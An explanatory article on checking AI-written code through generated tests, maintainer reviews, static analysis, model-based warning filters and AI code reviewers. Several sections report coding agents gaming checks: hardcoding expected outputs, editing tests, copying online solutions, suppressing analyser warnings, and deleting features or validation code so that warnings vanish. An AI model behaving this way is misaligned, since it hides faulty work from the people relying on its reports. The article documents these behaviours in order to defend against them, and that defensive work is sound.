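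*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta generates tests for code changes that a model has marked as high-risk. A language model reads the change with its title and summary, infers what the author intended, and lists ways the implementation could go wrong. It inserts each of these faults into the old code and writes tests that catch them. The system then runs the tests on the real change. A failure means that the change has altered some behaviour, possibly by introducing the fault the test was written to catch.

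Most of these failures are false alarms, because changes are supposed to alter behaviour, and generated tests often break over details such as the order of items in a list. The system therefore scores each failure with fixed rules and a panel of language models. This saved people from examining about 70% of the failures. Engineers examined the rest and decided which to raise with the author. The author receives a plain question, such as whether a value that used to be true should now be false, instead of a test to debug.

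The version that infers intent produced at least one failing test for 49 of 617 changes, or 7.9%. A simpler version, which treats the change as faulty, did so for 4.0%. In about six weeks, the team contacted 41 engineers, who confirmed eight defects, four of which would have caused serious failures in production.

That is a precision of 19.5%, after automatic and human screening. This rate is tolerable because authors needed only a few minutes to dismiss a false alarm. If we assume five minutes each, the 33 unconfirmed alerts took less than three hours of authors' time, which is little compared with the benefit of avoiding four serious failures. This estimate excludes the time engineers spent screening the failures. Recall is unknown, and the design limits it because a catching test must pass on the old code. Such a test can reveal that the timeout change broke free delivery, but not that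 the timeout itself doesn't work.

### Whether maintainers would merge code that passes

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, studied how often code that passes tests is good enough to merge (*Research Update*, 2025). An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. It passed the human authors' tests, which it never saw, in 38% of attempts. METR's staff then read 15 of its changes, including four that had passed, and found none fit to merge as it stood. All four passing changes lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke formatting or similar rules, and one had a fault in its core function. The staff estimated that each would take a person 26 minutes to fix on average, about a third of the time the original authors had needed for a typical task.

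Four changes is a small sample, and METR's staff don't maintain those projects. In a larger follow-up, METR (2026) paid four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three widely used Python projects, to review 296 AI-generated changes, most of which had passed the tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.7 Sonnet, 4 Opus and 4.5 Sonnet, and GPT-5 wrote the changes to resolve 95 issues from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers didn't know which changes came from a model.

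The maintainers also reviewed 47 human changes that had been merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model whose changes they accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. On that scale, maintainers' acceptance averaged 24 percentage points below the test results, and about half the generated changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

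The maintainers gave three kinds of reason for rejecting a change:

- It didn't solve the problem or had bugs.
- It broke other code.
- It was verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

Better tests could catch the first two, but a person or an AI reviewer has to read the code to catch most of the third. For the newer Claude models, a larger share of the rejections were about quality alone.

The gap would probably be smaller in practice than in the study. The agents had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. But METR told maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025.

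The best measurements of later models come from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. For its FrontierCode benchmark, maintainers write the grading criteria for tasks from their own projects, and software applies them. In June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks, according to Lu and colleagues. Cognition reports 45.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra on the October version, which has larger tasks and stricter criteria. Models earn points for meeting criteria and get zero for any change that fails an essential one, so the scores don't measure the share of changes that maintainers would merge. They do show that newer models are improving quickly on the qualities that METR's maintainers complained about, but still fall well short on hard tasks.

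Security shows a similar gap. Endor Labs, a security company, tested GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex agent and found that 82.1% of its solutions worked but only 34.1% passed the security tests. Ordinary tests check that a feature works for an honest user, and few imitate an attacker.

### Agents that satisfy the tests without doing the task

If the only instruction an agent can check is "make the tests pass", it may find a shortcut. When a test expects £7 for a two-kilogram parcel, the agent can write code that returns £7 for two kilograms and ignores every other weight. It can also edit the test. In METR's first study, the agent found the human author's solution on GitHub several times, and METR excluded those runs.

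*The Verification Horizon*, an article about Codex, summarises a June 2026 paper by Alibaba's Qwen team on how common this is in training. According to the article, agents rewarded for passing tests took such shortcuts 28.57% of the time when nothing restrained them. Monitoring the agents' steps as well as their final code cut the rate to 0.56%. These training rates may not apply to a finished product in daily use, but they suggest keeping a log of the agent's steps and checking it for edits to tests or searches for a ready-made answer.

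The simplest safeguard is to protect the test files. Telling the agent not to edit them helps, but enforcing this with a setting is better. The server can restore the approved versions of existing tests before each run, so the agent's edits to them have no effect. If the task requires a test to expect different behavior, the agent proposes the edit and a person approves it separately. Those few lines deserve a close reading because they change what counts as correct.

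Hidden tests go further, because an agent can't tailor its code to a test it has never seen. But the agent can work out what the tests expect if it sees detailed failure messages and can retry without limit. An agent with internet access may also find the solution online. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a benchmark that gives zero to runs that consulted a source containing the solution.

Hidden tests can also be too strict. OpenAI warns that tests written for one specific change can check that solution's details instead of the behaviour the task called for. A good hidden test for the checkout program would check that customers get a price within the time limit, whatever the agent named its functions.

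To reduce the risk of a shared misreading, a developer or a second agent can write the tests from the request alone, before seeing any code. Two copies of the same model may well misread an ambiguous request in the same way, so the tests are more reliable if a person checks the expected results or at least supplies a few examples. For the timeout, one sentence would be enough: "if the shipping program connects and then sends nothing, the customer sees the flat rate within about two seconds".

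A team can also test its safeguards. Before Cognition uses a task in its benchmark, the task's author and Devin both try to get a passing score with a wrong solution, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might. A team could have an agent spend an afternoon trying the same thing against its own tests, then add a new test to catch each wrong solution that passes.

### The cost of running more tests

Every added test uses computing time and delays the result. Mutation testing multiplies the computing time. If the suite takes six minutes, running it on 40 faulty copies of the code takes four hours on one machine. If the tests that reach the changed lines take only 20 seconds, running just those on all 40 copies takes about 13 minutes.

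The same selection speeds up ordinary testing. Some build tools record which files each test depends on, so the server can run only the tests that a change could affect. After a change to the shipping calculator, it would run the tests for the calculator and checkout but skip those for product photos. This saves little time if the change touches a library that everything uses. It can also miss dependencies that the build tool doesn't record, such as one program calling another over the network. A sensible compromise is to run the selected tests before the merge and the whole suite every few hours. A merge queue can further reduce the number of test runs by testing several changes together.

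Generated tests can enlarge a test suite very quickly. Meta's system produced 7,987 passing tests in a month as a by-product of its search for failing ones, and any that the company kept would run again on future changes. Foster and colleagues kept a test only if it caught a planted fault that no existing test caught, which is a good way to limit this growth.

Flaky tests pass or fail at random on the same code, perhaps because they depend on timing or on a server that is sometimes down. Even if each of 1,000 tests fails by chance only once in 10,000 runs, the chance that at least one fails in a given run is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. A team that tests 40 changes a day would investigate about four false failures daily and would soon start to ignore failed tests.

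The usual remedy for a flaky test, which can pass or fail on the same code, is to rerun it after a failure and accept a pass. This hides faults that appear only occasionally. If a fault makes a test fail in one run out of ten, the change is blocked only when both runs fail, which happens once in a hundred. It is safer to log every retry, move the flakiest tests out of the set that can block a merge, and give someone a deadline for repairing them. Until those tests are repaired, reviewers should treat the code they covered as untested.

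Performance tests are especially unreliable. Qi and colleagues cite earlier research on ten Java and Go projects whose performance test suites took between 11 minutes and 8.75 hours to run, with results that could vary by 50% or more. A single timing in a change's description is therefore poor evidence that the change made the code faster.

### Deciding when a class of changes needs less reading

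A team can sensibly decide that its tests are good enough only for one class of changes at a time, such as adding a new carrier to the shop's shipping calculator.

1. Define the class by something a machine can check, such as which files the change touches, and start with routine work. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects merged agents' typo fixes and edits to build settings more readily than new functions. A team can also measure its own agents. Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* describes 65 tasks that the data company made from its own merged changes, each with hidden tests that fail without the real fix and pass with it. Agents passed 80% of trials on changes in Java alone and 55% on changes that spanned Java and C++.

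2. Read the review comments on the last 100 or so changes in the class. Turn every complaint that a test could have raised into a test. If many of the others question whether the team wanted the change, the class still needs a reader, however good its tests are.

3. Plant faults in the code that these changes touch and examine every survivor. A fixed pass mark such as 80% is less useful than asking what harm each surviving fault would do. Then put back the real defects that escaped in the past year, one at a time, and confirm that the tests now catch them.

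4. Check that the tests are independent of the agent. The existing ones should be protected, and a person should have approved the expected results in the new ones.

5. Run a trial in which people still read every change, and count the serious problems they find after the tests have passed. A clean record means less than it seems to. If 3% of changes had a serious problem, a run of 100 without one would still happen about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Ruling out a rate of 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 clean changes. Since reviewers miss things too, defects found after the merge should count as well.

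6. Reduce the reading in stages. Reviewers might first read only the request, the tests and any differences from the old behaviour, while still reading every tenth change in full, chosen at random.

7. Keep following the changes after they merge. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) tracked 6,774 merged agent changes and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human changes in the same projects. If 10% of human changes needed a fix, that would mean about 15% of agents' changes. Little at the time of the merge distinguished the changes that later needed fixing. The clearest sign was the number of commits a change had taken, so one that needed unusually many should get a full reading.

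8. Return to full reading if defects rise, and repeat the trial when the team switches to a new model or substantially rewrites the code, because the earlier results may no longer apply.

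## Using static analysis without flooding reviewers with warnings

A test checks only the inputs that someone chose. Static analysis examines code without running it, so it can find faults on paths that no test has taken. But many of its warnings are wrong, and somebody has to read them to find out which.

### From type checks to data tracing

The simplest static analysis happens in the compiler, where a type checker confirms that each value is of the kind the code expects. This prevents errors such as multiplying a price by a postcode. Linters look for breaches of style rules and for known bad patterns. Even style rules can catch serious bugs. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* reports that a rule requiring braces after every "if" would have caught the bug that made a widely used security library accept invalid certificates in 2014.

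The same article describes a bug that is easy to introduce and hard to see. A Java program mixes the two halves of a 64-bit number by shifting it 32 places and XORing the result with the original. If a developer later changes the number to a 32-bit type, the code still compiles, but the shift does nothing, so the program XORs the number with itself and always gets zero. A checker with access to the number's type can detect this immediately, and Google fixed 31 cases in its own code.

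More advanced tools follow values from one function to another. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* describes a bug that Facebook's analyser, Infer, found in the OpenSSL security library. The code uses a result without checking that there is one, and the missing value comes from several function calls away. Infer finds the bug by summarising each function briefly, such as "may return nothing", and reusing the summary wherever other code calls that function. Taint analysis follows data from an untrusted source, such as a web form, to a sensitive operation, such as a database query. Facebook's taint analysis tool, Zoncolan, can process 100 million lines of code in under 30 minutes.

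Suppose the shop's shipping function returns no price when its time limit expires, and checkout adds the result to the basket total. An analyser can trace the missing price to the addition and warn of a crash, even if no test lets the limit expire. A custom rule could also require every network call to set time limits on both the connection and the response, which would have caught the agent's mistake of limiting only the connection. But no analyser can determine whether the flat rate should be £5 or £50, because that depends on what the shop wanted.

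### What false alarms cost

An analyser usually can't work out exactly which paths a program can take, so a cautious one also warns about paths that never happen. It might report the missing price even though an earlier check, outside the code it analyses, already rules that out.

Suppose again that 50 of 1,000 changes are defective, and that a tool has 60% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate among the 950 sound changes. It gives 30 correct warnings and, on average, 47.5 false ones. Precision is only 39% because sound changes far outnumber defective ones. Suppose also that a filter removes 80% of the false alarms and 10% of the correct warnings, and that checking each warning takes 10 minutes.

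| | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct warnings | 30 | 27 |
| False alarms | 47.5 | 9.5 |
| Precision | 39% | 74% |
| Checking time | 775 minutes | 365 minutes |
| Missed defects | 20 | 23 |

The filter saves 410 minutes but lets three more defects through, which is about 137 minutes saved per additional missed defect. If an escaped defect takes half a day to find and repair, the filter loses more time than it saves. However, this comparison assumes that people check every warning. If low precision leads them to skip more than a tenth of the unfiltered warnings, they catch fewer than 27 defects, and the filter then both saves time and catches more defects.

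Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, studied 433 warnings from an analyser that checks every commit at the Chinese company Tencent. 76% of the warnings were false, and each warning took 10 to 20 minutes to check. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) cites earlier research suggesting that a tool can be adopted if no more than 15% to 20% of its warnings are false.

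### What Google and Facebook learned

In 2006 Google began scanning its code every night with an analyser called FindBugs. It first posted the warnings on a separate dashboard, which few engineers visited. In May 2009 hundreds of engineers spent a week on the backlog, reviewing 3,954 warnings and fixing 640, or 16%. Many of the rest described real bugs that were not worth fixing.

Google later split its checks into two groups. A check may stop code from compiling only if it never flags correct code, concerns correctness and has an easy fix. Before turning on such a check, the team fixes every existing violation. Warnings from other checks appear as comments during review, through a platform called Tricorder. For these checks, Google allows up to 10% "effective false positives", which are warnings that developers don't act on, including correct ones they didn't understand.

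Reviewers can click "Please fix" or "Not useful" on each warning, and the Tricorder team disables an analyser that draws too many complaints. In January 2018, Tricorder was checking about 50,000 changes a day, and reviewers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" 250 times. That ratio is very good, but it excludes warnings that people ignored.

The contrast was even sharper at Facebook, which ran Infer on its Android app every night and assigned 20 to 30 of the findings to developers, who fixed almost none. When it ran the same analysis on each change and posted the findings as review comments, developers fixed over 70%. Facebook gave a figure of about 80% when it announced that it was making Infer open source. Developers explained that they already had the code in mind during review, whereas the nightly list interrupted other work and might concern code they had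 nothing to do with.

This was not a controlled experiment. The nightly trial was small, and warnings about old code tend to matter less because testing and daily use have already exposed the worst faults. Google's surveys found a similar pattern, with developers considering 74% of the problems flagged at compile time real, against 21% of those found in code already merged. Both explanations favor setting up a tool to report only the warnings that a change introduces, before the change is merged. Infer does this by comparing the warnings before and after the change, which takes about 15 minutes on average.

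### Models that write the fixes

Since then, language models have made it much easier to act on a warning. Interruptions do little to slow an agent down, so it can work through the backlog of warnings that developers ignored.

*WhatsCode* (Mao, Kapus and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at WhatsApp that uses a model to fix static analysis warnings. The system gives the model the warning and the 10 to 20 lines of code on each side of it, then runs the linter, the compiler and some tests on the fix. If any of them fails, the model gets the error and tries again, up to five times. A person reviews the fix only after these checks.

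Across 11 kinds of warning, people merged more than 1,000 of these fixes. The share merged without human edits ranged from 9% to 100%. It was 87% for Infer's warnings and 18% for those from Clang-Tidy, another analyser. Part of the variation came from who reviewed the fixes. A dedicated team handled the Infer fixes. Fixes for one Android rule went to whichever team owned the code, and those teams often ignored them, so only 31% merged and a backlog of fixes built up.

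ByteDance offers generated fixes for linter warnings on its review page. *BitsAI-Fix* (Li, Long and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 5,000 developers have used them to resolve over 12,000 warnings. The system reruns the linter on each fix before showing it, and senior engineers who checked a set of fixes by hand judged about 85% correct. The paper warns that a model trained to satisfy the compiler and the linter tends to produce code that passes both but is still wrong. One fix for a possible numeric overflow also reworded an unrelated error message, and the developer rejected it.

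The tests should run again after every fix. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLMs in Fixing Maintainability Issues in Real-World Projects* (2025), older models broke tests in 7% to 15% of their attempts to tidy up code.

### Models that filter the warnings

A model can also classify warnings as real or false before anyone reads them. The evidence for this is weaker than for generated fixes because it comes mainly from past warnings and benchmarks rather than filters in daily use.

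Du and colleagues tested several filters on the Tencent warnings. Asking a model directly gave a precision of under 30%. The best method used static analysis to extract the conditions that must hold for the fault to occur, then had the model check whether they could all hold at once. It removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms, depending on the model, and kept 75% to 88% of the real bugs. At 10 minutes a warning, the model that kept the most real bugs would cut checking time from about 72 hours to about 19, but the filter would hide about 13 of the 105 real bugs.

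The share of real defects that a filter hides depends heavily on the type of defect. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) tested an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 on a standard set of small Java programs with planted security holes. The agent wrongly dismissed 1% of the holes that let an attacker tamper with database queries, but 85% of those caused by weak hashing, an outdated way of scrambling data. Query tampering can be detected by following how data moves through the code, while detecting weak hashing requires knowing which methods are no longer safe. The agent may also have treated the hashing warnings as advice on good practice. On 50 warnings from recent C and C++ projects, the same agent dismissed only one of 28 real problems.

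Dismissing a warning is harder than confirming one, because a single failing run proves that a bug exists, but dismissal requires ruling out every possible failing run. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an Android audio driver. The code rejects any count above 16 and then uses the count to fill a list with 16 places, which looks safe. But the count is a 64-bit number that the program cuts to 32 bits after the check. A huge negative number can pass the check and then become 17 when cut, so the program writes past the end of the list. An earlier model-based filter and a manual review both missed this bug.

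Their system, EVIDENT, has the model write a small program that sets up just enough of the driver for an analyser to examine the suspicious line precisely, for every possible input value. Separate checks reject the program if it narrows those inputs or skips part of the reported path. EVIDENT discards a warning only if the analyser then rules out the error. The team compared EVIDENT with OpenAI's Codex agent, which decided for itself which warnings to discard, on 200 warnings, 40 of them real.

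| Filter | False alarms removed | Real defects hidden | Precision of remaining warnings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Best recall at Tencent (Du and colleagues) | 94% | 12% | 83% |
| Agent on planted security holes (*Sifting the Noise*) | 94% | 22% | 93% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 (Li and colleagues) | 78% | 45% | 38% |
| Codex, told to be cautious (Li and colleagues) | 77% | 28% | 44% |
| EVIDENT with GPT-5.5 (Li and colleagues) | 64% | 0% | 41% |

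Only the last three rows are directly comparable, because the others come from different sets of warnings. Codex removed more false alarms than EVIDENT, but it also discarded so many real bugs that their share of the remaining warnings barely rose or even fell. EVIDENT discarded none of the 40 real bugs, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A tool that discards 7% of real bugs would still keep all 40 about one time in 18 (0.93⁴⁰ ≈ 0.055). EVIDENT also takes about 10 minutes of computing and costs about $0.50 per warning, and the team tested it only on Android drivers.

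A team can limit the damage by letting a model discard only the types of warning it has handled well in tests on known defects. For other types, the model can add its assessment and leave the warning visible. People should also check a random sample of the discarded warnings each week. If the model returns no result, the system should keep the warnings, as *QASecClaw* (2026) does.

Repairing a noisy rule is often better than filtering its output. If a taint analyser keeps warning about addresses that the shop's own code has already cleaned, an engineer can add the cleaning function to the rule once. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* takes this approach, refining the rules of the security analyser CodeQL to account for recurring causes of false alarms. An engineer can read and test such an edit much more easily than a model's case-by-case judgements.

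### Which rules block, advise or go back to the agent

With generated changes, a warning can go to the agent before any person sees the change. Each rule then needs one of three settings.

| Setting | Suitable rules | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Block the merge | Almost no false alarms, and a fault that is never acceptable | A network call with no response limit |
| Return to the agent | A precise location, a clear goal and an automatic recheck | A missing price that checkout doesn't handle |
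| Advise the reviewer | Under about 10% false alarms, but the right answer needs judgement | A retry loop that could multiply traffic |

Warnings from a blocking rule can also go to the agent first, so that they stop the merge only if the agent fails to fix them. The settings should apply to a whole project. When Google let individual developers customise FindBugs, people working on the same code saw different warnings. A new rule can start as advice and begin to block merges once the team has measured its false alarms and fixed the existing violations.

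Returning warnings to the agent seems to work well. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted 31 defects in 25 changes to open-source projects and had three Claude models repair them. When the models were told only to review the change and fix any problems, they produced a working repair in 26% to 46% of runs. When a checker also gave them the location of each defect and the goal of the repair, they succeeded in 69% to 93% of runs. The mid-sized model with the checker's findings did twice as well as the largest model without them, at about a fifth of the cost.

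The checker found all 31 defects, but Wynter's company sells it, so another tool may not do as well. Most of the defects broke a project's own rules, such as which part of a program may use which other part. Nine free analysers with their standard settings found only eight of them. A team that wants similar gains will probably have to write down its own rules, and reviewers' repeated complaints are a good place to start.

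The loop has two weaknesses. First, an agent may alter correct code to satisfy a false alarm. When Wynter asked the models to review five changes without defects, the models altered the code in 64% to 100% of runs. The agent should therefore be able to dispute a warning and give its reason for a person to read. Second, an agent may treat the warnings as a complete list of faults. In one case, the checker reported only one of four broken function calls. The smallest model usually fixed that call and stopped, although it had fixed the whole problem in every run without the checker. The instructions should tell the agent to look for related faults and to pass the change to a person after a set number of attempts, such as three.

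### Silencing a rule instead of fixing the fault

An agent told to clear warnings can do so without fixing the code, most directly by suppressing them. In Java code checked by the analyser SonarQube, the comment "//NOSONAR" hides every warning on its line. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) points out that an annotation can hide one rule throughout a class, including in code added later. Both exist so that developers can dismiss false alarms. An agent could also edit the analyser's settings to skip the file.

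Models can also clear a warning by deleting the code that caused it. When Wynter's checker reported only the planted defects, each model removed the new feature in 17 to 29 of its 125 runs. When the checker also reported deleted files, this fell to between 0 and 7 runs. But it missed some cases in which the model kept the file and deleted the useful part. In two of the Python changes, models deleted the code that validated the data, which satisfied a rule about which parts of the program may depend on each other.

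Code that satisfies the analyser's rule but is still wrong is the hardest to detect. For example, if the analyser warns that the shipping price may be missing, the agent can replace a missing price with zero. This removes the warning and stops the crash, but every customer whose request times out then gets free delivery.

Four checks catch most of this:

- Run the analyser with the settings from the main codebase, so that the agent's edits to them have no effect.
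- Search each change for new suppression comments and annotations. Require a written reason and a person's approval for each, and keep it to a single line where possible.
- Compare the code before and after the agent's repair, and flag any file, function or validation step that has disappeared. A warning that vanished along with its code should count as unresolved until someone confirms that the deletion was right.
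- Rerun the feature's tests after the repair, using copies that the agent can't edit. A test that expects the flat rate after a timeout would catch the free delivery.

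## Adding AI reviewers

A static analyser finds only the kinds of fault its rules describe. If a developer asks an agent to use a flat rate when a shipping price is missing, and the agent uses zero instead, the code may break none of those rules. An AI reviewer can compare the edit with the request and point out the difference without a rule about shipping prices. But it is less predictable than an analyser and may miss the same mistake next time.

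### From the edited lines to a posted comment

The simplest AI reviewer sends the edited lines to a language model and posts its response. This is fast, but many faults lie in how an edit affects code elsewhere. *DeputyDev* (Khare, Saini and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a function that calculates an order's total. A developer edits it to reject discounts above 50%. The edit looks harmless, but another part of the program passes each customer's loyalty discount to the function, and may now fail for customers whose discount is above 50%.

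DeputyDev is an AI reviewer built by the Indian online pharmacy Tata 1mg. It splits the codebase into functions and classes and searches for those that share words with the edit or resemble it in meaning. It also uses the change's title and description, the Jira task and any linked design document.

Newer AI reviewers can open files and run commands. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reviewer in OpenAI's Codex. In the paper's tests, a model that could read the whole codebase and run code caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than one that was given only the edited lines.

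An AI reviewer sometimes needs access to more than one codebase to find a bug. In March 2026 Anthropic released a faulty change to Claude Code. When someone resumed a session after an hour's break, the program was supposed to discard the model's old reasoning once, but it kept doing so at every later step, which made Claude forgetful. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the bug got past several human and automated reviews as well as the tests. When Anthropic later reran its AI reviewer on the faulty changes with access to the other codebases involved, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug but the older Opus 4.6 did not. This test covered only one bug, and Anthropic already knew which changes to look at. Anthropic has since begun giving its reviewer access to additional codebases.

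After receiving the context, the model lists possible defects. DeputyDev runs six agents in parallel, each checking one thing: security, documentation, performance, maintainability, errors, or whether the change does what the task required. Narrow instructions may make each search more thorough, but the team pays for six searches, and several agents may report the same problem.

Many of the proposals will be wrong, so a good AI reviewer checks them before showing them to anyone. One way that takes little compute is a second pass. DeputyDev returns each agent's comments to the model and asks it to reconsider. Spotlight, a reviewer at Meta, has a separate critic step that keeps a finding only if the claim is correct, fits the purpose of the change and the rules of the framework, gives the author something to act on, and would satisfy a senior engineer.

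An AI reviewer can check a suspected bug by running the code, which gives stronger evidence than a second review pass because that pass may repeat the first one's mistake. For example, if the reviewer suspects that checkout can still hang, it can write a stand-in shipping program that accepts the connection and then sends nothing. If checkout hangs, the review comment can include the failing run as proof.

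*From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik et al., 2026) compared Spotlight with Meta's existing AI reviewer, which used the same model with a single prompt. The test covered 208 generated changes in which human reviewers had found real problems. Spotlight found 9.7% of those problems, and the older reviewer found 3.3%. Spotlight's precision was 10.8%, compared with 3.6% for the older reviewer, and it took 55 seconds, while the older reviewer took more than five minutes. All four percentages are low, partly because a finding counted as correct only if a human reviewer had raised the same problem.

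Finally, the reviewer ranks what is left and posts it. DeputyDev drops comments below a confidence threshold and merges comments about the same line. Claude Code's reviewer posts one overview and separate comments on specific bugs. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, studied 54,713 AI comments in 341 public Python projects. A ready-made edit attached to a comment was the best predictor that developers would resolve it, and they were less likely to act on long, complex comments.

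### When a comment is worth posting

Trębacz and colleagues give a rule for deciding which findings to post. A comment's expected value is

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose the AI reviewer is 80% sure that checkout can hang. Fixing the fault now would save 60 minutes of later work, checking the comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm costs another 10 in lost concentration and trust. The comment is worth

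0.8 × 60 − 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 41 minutes

A second comment warns that a function might be slow. It has a 20% chance of being right and would save 20 minutes:

0.2 × 20 − 5 − 0.8 × 10 = −9 minutes

The AI reviewer should post the first and drop the second.

Setting the value to zero gives the lowest probability at which a comment is worth posting:

(cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) / (cost saved + cost of a false alarm)

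With the same costs, a comment that would save 20 minutes needs a 50% chance of being right (15/30), one that would save an hour needs 21% (15/70), and one that would save an eight-hour day needs 3% (15/490). A single confidence threshold for all comments therefore either lets through too many trivial remarks or hides too many serious warnings. A remark that would save three minutes isn't worth posting even if it is certainly right, because checking it takes five. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook.

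The rule depends on accurate probabilities. A model's stated confidence may be too high, so a team should collect the comments rated at about 80% and count how many were right. If only half were, a comment that would save 20 minutes if right has an expected net saving of zero (0.5 × 20 − 5 − 0.5 × 10 = 0), rather than the 9 minutes calculated from the stated confidence.

The harm from false alarms also depends on who reads the comments. If the coding agent checks them first, people spend less time on them, so the AI reviewer can post more. But false alarms still do harm, because agents told to fix a problem often alter correct code, as Wynter found. OpenAI uses two different checkers for a similar reason. The one that grades code during training may be oversensitive, but for the one that comments on developers' changes, OpenAI accepts somewhat lower recall in return for fewer false alarms.

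### Results at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI runs its reviewer on every change its own staff submit, and by October 2025 the reviewer was also handling more than 100,000 outside changes a day. It comments on 36% of the changes that Codex wrote alone. Authors edit the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on human changes. If no change got more than one comment, authors edited about one in six of the Codex changes as a result (0.36 × 0.46 ≈ 0.17). An edit is a reasonable sign that the comment was useful, but an author may also make one because it's easier than arguing.

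To measure recall, Trębacz and colleagues collected serious problems that an earlier AI reviewer had reported and the authors had confirmed. They then varied how much computing the new reviewer could use. The reviewer found a large share of these problems even with a small fraction of the computing the coding agent had used to write the code, and extra computing mostly reduced false alarms. Finding one fault often takes less work than writing a correct change, because a single failing case is enough to show that the code is wrong.

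This test includes only defects that the earlier AI reviewer or the staff had caught, so recall on all real defects is probably lower. If the reviewer finds something new, a person has to check it before it can be scored.

Anthropic uses Claude Code's reviewer on nearly all its own changes. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the share of changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. The reviewer found something in 84% of changes over 1,000 lines, with 7.5 findings on average, and in 31% of changes under 50 lines. It also caught a one-line edit that looked routine but would have stopped a service from authenticating users.

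Engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect, but precision could be below 99% because a busy engineer can ignore a wrong comment without marking it. The rise from 16% to 54% measures how much the reviewer comments, and would be the same if many of the comments were unimportant.

A review takes about 20 minutes and typically costs $15 to $25. If an engineer's time costs $100 an hour, a $20 review has to save an average of 12 minutes to break even, counting the many changes in which it finds nothing. Other reviewers are much cheaper. *Intuition to Evidence* (Kumar, Khare and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeputyDev's reviews cost $18,683 over five months, at about 3,000 changes a month, or roughly $1.25 per change.

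Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports the most informative result. Anthropic ran its AI reviewer on old changes and found that reviewing every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. This is better evidence than comment counts because each of these bugs had escaped the existing checks and caused a real failure. However, Anthropic did not publish the number of bugs or the number of false alarms on harmless changes. The estimate also assumes that the change's author would have understood the comment and acted on it.

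### What AI reviewers comment on

Maddila and colleagues sorted comments at Meta by topic, using a language model.

| Topic | Human comments | AI comments | AI comments that engineers acted on |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correctness and reliability | 44.4% | 25.5% | 46.1% |
| Code quality | 19.2% | 22.9% | 19.0% |
| Security | 19.1% | 2.0% | 20.1% |
| Best practices | 7.2% | 30.8% | 3.5% |
| Performance | 6.6% | 2.7% | 8.1% |
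| Design | 3.6% | 16.2% | 3.3% |

AI reviewers at Meta rarely mentioned security and often commented on best practices. But the AI comments that engineers acted on covered much the same topics as the human ones. Maddila and colleagues conclude that the problem is what the AI reviewer writes, since engineers will act on an AI comment about something they care about. That seems right, and it suggests that an easy improvement would be to tell the AI reviewer to concentrate on correctness, security and performance, and to leave style to a linter.

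The gap is probably smaller than the table suggests. The human column includes only comments that led to an edit, while the AI column also includes comments that engineers ignored. If people make many remarks about best practices that nobody acts on, the human column omits them. The shares also depend on how researchers sort comments. In Bacchelli and Bird's count at Microsoft, security made up less than 1% of human comments. The shares don't measure recall either. An AI reviewer that writes ten times as many comments as a person could devote only 2% of them to security and still find as many security problems as the person does.

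Human reviewers also ask questions. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations in 300 public projects. When people reviewed human-written code, they used 31% of their opening comments to try to understand it, for example by asking why the author had removed something. Over 95% of AI comments proposed an improvement or reported a defect. If an AI reviewer doesn't ask about the reasons for a choice, such as a two-second timeout, the human reviewer still has to.

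### How often comments lead to edits

Estimates of how useful AI comments are range from 17% to 99%, mostly because researchers count different things.

| What counts as success | AI comments |
|---|---:|
| No engineer marked the finding as incorrect (Anthropic) | over 99% |
| Someone marked the comment as resolved or said they had fixed the problem (Cynthia and colleagues) | 71% |
| The author edited the code afterwards (Trębacz and colleagues) | 46% to 53% |
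| The suggested code is in the merged version (Zhong and colleagues) | 16.6% |

The 71% is a generous measure because developers can mark a comment as resolved just to close it. The 16.6% is a strict measure because it covers only comments that proposed specific code and counts a suggestion as rejected if the developer fixes the problem another way. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 rejected AI suggestions that had drawn a reply. The developer had used a different fix in 24% of cases, the suggestion was wrong in 28.7%, and it was unnecessary in 16.4%.

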